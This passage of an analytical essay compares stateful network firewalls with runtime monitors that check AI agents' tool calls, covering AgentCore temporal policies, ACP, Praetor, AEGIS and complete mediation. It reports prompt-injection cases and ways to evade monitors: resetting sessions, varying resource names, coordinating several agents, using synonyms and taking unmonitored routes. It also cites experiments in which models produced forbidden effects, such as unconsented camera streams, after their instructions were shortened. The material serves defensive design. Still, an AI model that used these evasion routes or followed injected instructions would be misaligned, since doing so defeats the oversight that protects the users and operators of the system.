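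Writing a separate contract for every tool leaves a lot of room for mistakes. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through seven rules for a private bank's trading agent, and several of the printed policies don't match their descriptions:

- The rule that caps a session's trades at $60,000 adds up a cost field from requests for market prices, not from trades.
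- The bank wants the agent to lose its trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from a human advisor. The printed policy permits trades *unless* there was contact in the last 15 minutes, which is the reverse.
- Most of the rules for trades are separate permits. AgentCore needs only one permit to apply, so if the bank installed them all, a trade would have to satisfy only one of them.

A bank that tested these policies would probably catch the errors, but a firewall administrator never has to write the rules of TCP.

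### Repeats and wrong decisions

TCP sequence numbers let a receiver discard duplicate data, so a firewall that can't determine whether a packet arrived can let the sender's retransmission through. A monitor can allow a repeated tool call on the same basis only if the tool offers something similar, such as an idempotency key, and many tools don't.

The shop can't rely on TCP's protection against duplicates either, although its refund requests travel over TCP. If the refund tool times out and resends the request on a new connection, TCP treats the second request as new data and delivers both, so the provider may pay the refund twice.

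A firewall's mistakes also tend to do less lasting harm than a monitor's. If a firewall wrongly drops a packet, the sender usually transmits it again within seconds. If it wrongly passes a forged one, the receiver's own checks will often reject it. A refund paid by mistake may be final, because the shop has no reliable way to take the money back. Although a single packet can also do permanent damage if it reaches a vulnerable machine, a firewall can safely guess about individual packets much more often than a monitor can guess about refunds.

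### Losing the record

Deleting an entry from a firewall's table normally makes the firewall stricter. An entry mainly serves to let packets through, so without it the firewall drops the server's next packet. (Linux's habit of adopting connections already under way is a partial exception, because it loosens the window check.)

With a monitor, the effect depends on the rule:

| Lost record | Rule that depends on it | Next decision |
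|---|---|---|
| Order 17 was delivered | Refund only delivered orders | Stricter: refuse until someone reads the status again |
| The shop refunded $80 | Refunds total at most $120 | Laxer: may allow another $80 |
| An $80 refund timed out | Refunds total at most $120 | Laxer: may allow another $80 |
| The agent read private data | No outside messages after reading private data | Laxer: may allow the message |

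When the record of past events is lost, a rule that requires a past event becomes stricter, but a rule that requires the *absence* of one becomes laxer. The danger comes from treating an empty record as proof that nothing happened. A monitor that treated the record as incomplete would keep every possible earlier total in *K* and refuse the refund.

A fresh lookup recovers some of the lost information, such as a completed refund. Pending refunds are the worst records for a monitor to lose, because the lookup shows them as $0 and the monitor's own record may be the only evidence that they exist.

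*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that records how sensitive the data in a session has become. The recorded level can rise but never fall, so the record can only make the monitor stricter. When the next call would break a rule at the current level, the monitor revokes the session and runs no further tools. This works as long as the agent can't continue the same job in a new session with a clean record.

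### Rules over a session: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of Amazon's gateway for checking tool calls. The gateway refuses a call by default and allows it only if a permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Its ordinary rules depend only on the current call, but AWS's *Temporal policies* documents an extension whose rules also depend on earlier events in the same session.

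AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event that the gateway records:

- **Request:** the gateway authorized a call.
- **Response:** the tool returned successfully. This event includes the tool's output.
- **Error:** the gateway refused the call, or the tool returned an error.

A rule can require that a matching event happened within a certain time, or that a condition has held since some event. It can also count events or add up their amounts. No time window can be longer than 24 hours.

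Because rules can refer to a tool's output, the shop could write its delivery rule like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop gateway>")
when temporal {
  formerly within 5m AgentCore::Action::"Shop___get_delivery"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    output.status: "delivered"
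  }
};
```

Unlike a read-first rule, this one requires the lookup to return "delivered" for the same order. However, `formerly` accepts any matching event in the window. If the carrier corrects a mistaken scan and a second lookup returns "in transit", the first result still satisfies the rule until it is five minutes old. To prevent this, the shop would have to add a condition that no lookup has returned a different status since.

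#### An approval that a timeout doesn't use up

One of AWS's examples makes each approval good for a single transfer. It permits a transfer if an approval came back within the last hour and no transfer has *completed* since then. Completion means that the gateway has recorded a response event. Applied to order 17, that definition causes trouble when a reply goes missing:

| Time | What happens | Completed refund on record? | Can the agent use the approval? |
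|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A manager approves the $80 refund | No | Yes |
| 10:01 | The provider pays $80, but its reply gets lost | No | Yes |
| 10:02 | The agent proposes $80 again | No | Yes, so the gateway allows it |

AWS doesn't discuss timeouts, so this is an untested inference from the event definitions. The same gap seems to exist while a first transfer is still running. *Agenra* avoids this gap by marking the approval as used before the tool runs, much as LeanGuard reserves a single-use action in advance.

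The shop could close the gap in AgentCore by counting requests instead of responses. AWS's example spending cap does this. The gateway records a request when it authorizes the call, so a timed-out transfer still counts toward the cap.

#### Whose session is it?

A cap covers only one session, and the calling application can start a new session with an empty history by choosing a new identifier. AWS therefore warns that a limit on calls per session is not a security control against a determined caller. The risk is smaller if ordinary application code sets the identifier, because the model then can't reset its own limits.

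Ordinary use can also reset a session's history. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, a session expires after 24 hours without activity. Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends the active sessions, and each replacement starts with no history. After a reset, the delivery rule requires one extra lookup, while a spending cap starts counting again from zero.

More fundamentally, a session is the wrong unit for the refund limit. A firewall can judge a packet using only the earlier packets in the same connection, but the refunds on order 17 may come from two conversations a week apart, or from agents working for different employees. AgentCore keeps a separate history for each caller, even when callers use the same session identifier. The shop can use session rules to make the agent check the delivery status, but it needs a limit in the order database or at the payment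 provider to control the total refunded.

### Counting repeats: Agent Control Protocol

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) tests how much difference a record of earlier calls makes. The protocol (ACP) gives each request a risk score based on the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, the circumstances and the agent's recent behavior. By default, ACP approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those that score higher.

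The experiment sent 500 identical requests for a financial transfer, each with a base score of 35. A version without memory used the same scoring but received zero for every count of earlier requests, so it approved all 500. With memory, ACP responded as follows:

| Requests | What the record adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing | Approve |
| 3–10 | 15 points for repetition within five minutes | Send to a person |
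| 11–13 | Another 20 points for more than ten requests in a minute | Deny |
| 14–500 | A lockout after three denials | Block |

ACP therefore approved 2 requests, escalated 8, denied 3 and blocked the other 487 during the lockout. This shows that a check needs memory to detect repetition, which is true almost by definition. In a later comparison, Fernandez found that Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine without memory of its own, also denied repeats once the caller supplied a running count, which the caller then has to keep accurate.

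ACP counts patterns and doesn't verify preconditions. The experiment did not establish whether any of the 500 transfers was owed. If the shop gave refunds the same scores, ACP would approve two $80 refunds on order 17 while the parcel was in transit, for a total of $160, and flag only the third.

ACP can also block a legitimate transfer. In a demonstration with the model DeepSeek-R1:8B, a weather report contained hidden instructions to send $9,999 to an attacker. ACP denied the agent's two attempts to do so, then denied a legitimate $50 transfer to a savings account, because it scored transfers by the kind of action and the class of account, not by the amount or recipient. Because this was the third denial, ACP also locked the agent out for five minutes. Fernandez notes that a real deployment would put a savings account in a less restricted class, in which case ACP would have referred the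 transfer to a person.

#### Choosing what to count

ACP's results also show that a decision can depend on which events the record groups together. An earlier version counted all of an agent's requests in one total. Eleven harmless reads of public data raised the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, which changed the decision from human review to denial. The current version avoids this error by counting each combination of agent, action and resource separately.

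However, narrower counts are easier to avoid. In one test, ten repeated requests each started at 55 points. Slightly changing the resource name each time kept the repetition rule from applying, so ACP sent all ten to a person and denied none. Separate agents also get separate counts, so five agents working together received ten approvals where one would have received two. This is less of a problem for a firewall because TCP determines which packets belong to a connection.

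### Learning what is normal: Praetor

ACP's designers chose its rules by hand. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) instead builds a firewall, Praetor, from records of an agent behaving properly. This approach goes back to intrusion detection research in the 1990s, which characterized a program's normal behavior by its short sequences of system calls.

#### Building the profile

1. **States.** Praetor reads through the recorded runs and creates a state for each tool call, made up of the tool's name and the names of up to three calls before it. Sending an email after writing a summary is therefore a different state from sending one straight after reading a ticket.
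2. **Transitions.** If one state followed another in any run, Praetor adds a permitted step between them.
3. **Arguments.** Each step also gets limits on the call's arguments. A number must fall within the observed range, widened by 5% of the value at each end. A category must match an observed value exactly. For text, a small model turns each string into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a new string must lie near the observed ones.
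4. **Pruning.** Praetor removes states with fewer than three recorded steps leading out of them. Taken literally, this would also delete the last state of every task, so the program presumably makes an exception.

The result is an automaton, the same kind of map that Sapien uses to track an agent's position in a task. At runtime, Praetor checks whether the proposed call is a permitted step from the current state and whether its arguments fit. If so, the call runs and the position moves forward. Otherwise, Praetor refuses the call and the position does not change.

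Suppose a support agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. A ticket contains a hidden instruction to immediately email the contents to an attacker. The email tool is on the agent's list and the address is well formed, but no recorded run went straight from reading to emailing, so Praetor blocks the call. In the customer service profile, only 1.8 of the 15 tools are available on average at each point.

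#### Results

Dang compared Praetor with Aegis, a firewall that scans the contents of each call separately. These are the attack success rates in three structured jobs (customer service, operating system tasks and database administration):

| Attacks | No firewall | Aegis | Praetor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over five kinds | 79.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% |
| Data theft in several steps | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% |

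A fixed allowlist, which needs no history, would have provided some of this protection. In customer service, 42% of the blocked data theft attempts used a tool that never appeared in the agent's profile. For operating system tasks, the share was only 15%.

Praetor did less well with jobs that vary more. 8.6% of attacks succeeded against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent, and the average over all five jobs was 5.6%.

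The rate of blocked legitimate tasks depends heavily on how current and complete the profile is:

| Profile | Legitimate tasks that failed |
|---|---|
| Built from the original 400 training runs | 2.0% (2 of 100) |
| Rebuilt from a collection of 5,000 runs | 0.2% |
| Original profile after a change to a fifth of the tools | 24.0% |
| Updated with 350 sequences that people had approved | 3.8% |

The 2.0% comes from only 100 test tasks, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.0%. Dang estimates that the update would take 8.75 hours of staff time, or a minute and a half per sequence. That seems optimistic if reviewers have to judge whether each sequence was proper.

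#### Why familiar behavior isn't permission

Praetor's states contain the names of earlier tools but not their results. In a normal run for the shop, the agent reads the order, reads the delivery status and issues a refund. If the carrier reports that order 17 is "in transit", the shop's rule forbids the refund. Praetor would still allow it, because the agent has followed the usual sequence and $80 is an ordinary amount.

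The short memory causes a related problem, because a refund drops out of the current state after four further calls. If past customers often had two orders refunded in one conversation, the agent could then repeat the usual lookups and refund order 17 twice. The steps would look just like those for a second order, and only the limits on the order number could distinguish them.

Praetor can also be too strict. If a customer service agent had never handled a parcel returned by a neighbor, the right sequence of calls might be new, and Praetor would refuse it even if the records clearly showed that the refund was due. Like other rules inferred from past runs, the profile reflects what the agent has done rather than what policy permits. Dang assumes that someone has verified every training run as harmless, which excludes recorded attacks but doesn't fix this weakness.

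An automaton can rest on stronger evidence than Praetor's. *Soteria* also allows only certain calls in each state, but it gets those states from a formally verified plan. In one example, an agent cancelling a reservation tries to skip the check that the passenger hasn't flown yet. Soteria blocks the call and lists the available ones, and the agent goes back to the check. The plan requires this check, no matter how often past agents skipped it.

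### Exact fields and the meaning of text

A firewall can compare a port number with its rules exactly. A monitor can do the same with an order number, an amount or a status code, but often not with the contents of a message.

When Dang replaced words in malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% of 500 variants stayed close enough to normal text to pass Praetor's limits on text. Requiring an exact match for sensitive fields, such as file paths and database queries, cut this to 0.4%. That figure assumes the list of sensitive fields is complete, and exact matching can't work for the body of an email, which is supposed to be different each time.

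Looking for dangerous patterns has the opposite weakness. The firewall in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) searches the text in each call for 22 patterns associated with attacks. It blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's own test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were legitimate database queries that contained "or", a word that attackers also use to make a query return more than it should.

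Anand and colleagues leave such questions to MENTOR's labeler, and Tiffany and colleagues leave them to Sapien's scoped judges, which they describe as a best effort. A fair comparison with firewalls should recognize that an ordinary stateful firewall doesn't attempt this job, so it can pass a fraudulent email in valid packets without making a mistake. People expect more of a monitor because the harm often lies in what the message means.

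### Complete mediation in practice

An office firewall can't filter traffic from a laptop connected to a phone's mobile network. Monitors likewise miss actions that don't pass through them, and all three agent firewalls have known ways around them. Aegis attaches to the software library through which the agent contacts its model, so Yuan and colleagues exclude any call made outside that library. Dang likewise excludes direct calls to a service. AgentCore governs only traffic through its gateway. AWS adds that temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and agent software in a different account or region. If a request passes through a company's own servers, those servers must forward an identity token for the rules to work.

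Logs can't show that every route is monitored. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a log of the normal route looks the same whether the agent behaved safely or caused harm by an unmonitored route. A guarantee therefore requires complete mediation, in which every action passes through a trusted checkpoint.

Their experiments also show why the checkpoint should be outside the model. They took twelve sets of instructions for agents that control things like cameras and door access, and deleted every instruction whose removal didn't hurt performance on authorized tasks. This removed at least 94.5% of the text for each of four models, including rules about consent that the tests had never exercised. The researchers then made requests that lacked authority, for example to stream from a camera when a resident had not agreed:

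| Model | Forbidden effects, shortened instructions | Rule restored in the prompt | Rule enforced at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 43 of 108 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.6 | 58 of 108 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma4:31b | 108 of 108 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 56 of 108 | 1 | 0 |

The checkpoint's zeros depend on the simulated world having no other route to the protected effects. The checkpoint also had a drawback, because GPT-5.6-sol completed too few authorized tasks with it in place to meet the researchers' standard.

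Agents that can operate a screen are harder to monitor fully, because the same email might leave through a tool call or a click in a mail program. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps one record across both channels. If a contacts lookup returns a phone number, the monitor can recognize that number later in a calendar note or an email, even when a different agent writes it. The monitor uses its own observations, rather than an agent's account, to determine where the number came from.

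For refunds, the shop can take the simpler option of keeping the payment provider's credentials away from the agent, as Ciliberto and colleagues do for their ledger. A network engineer does something similar by running the office's only outside cable through the firewall.
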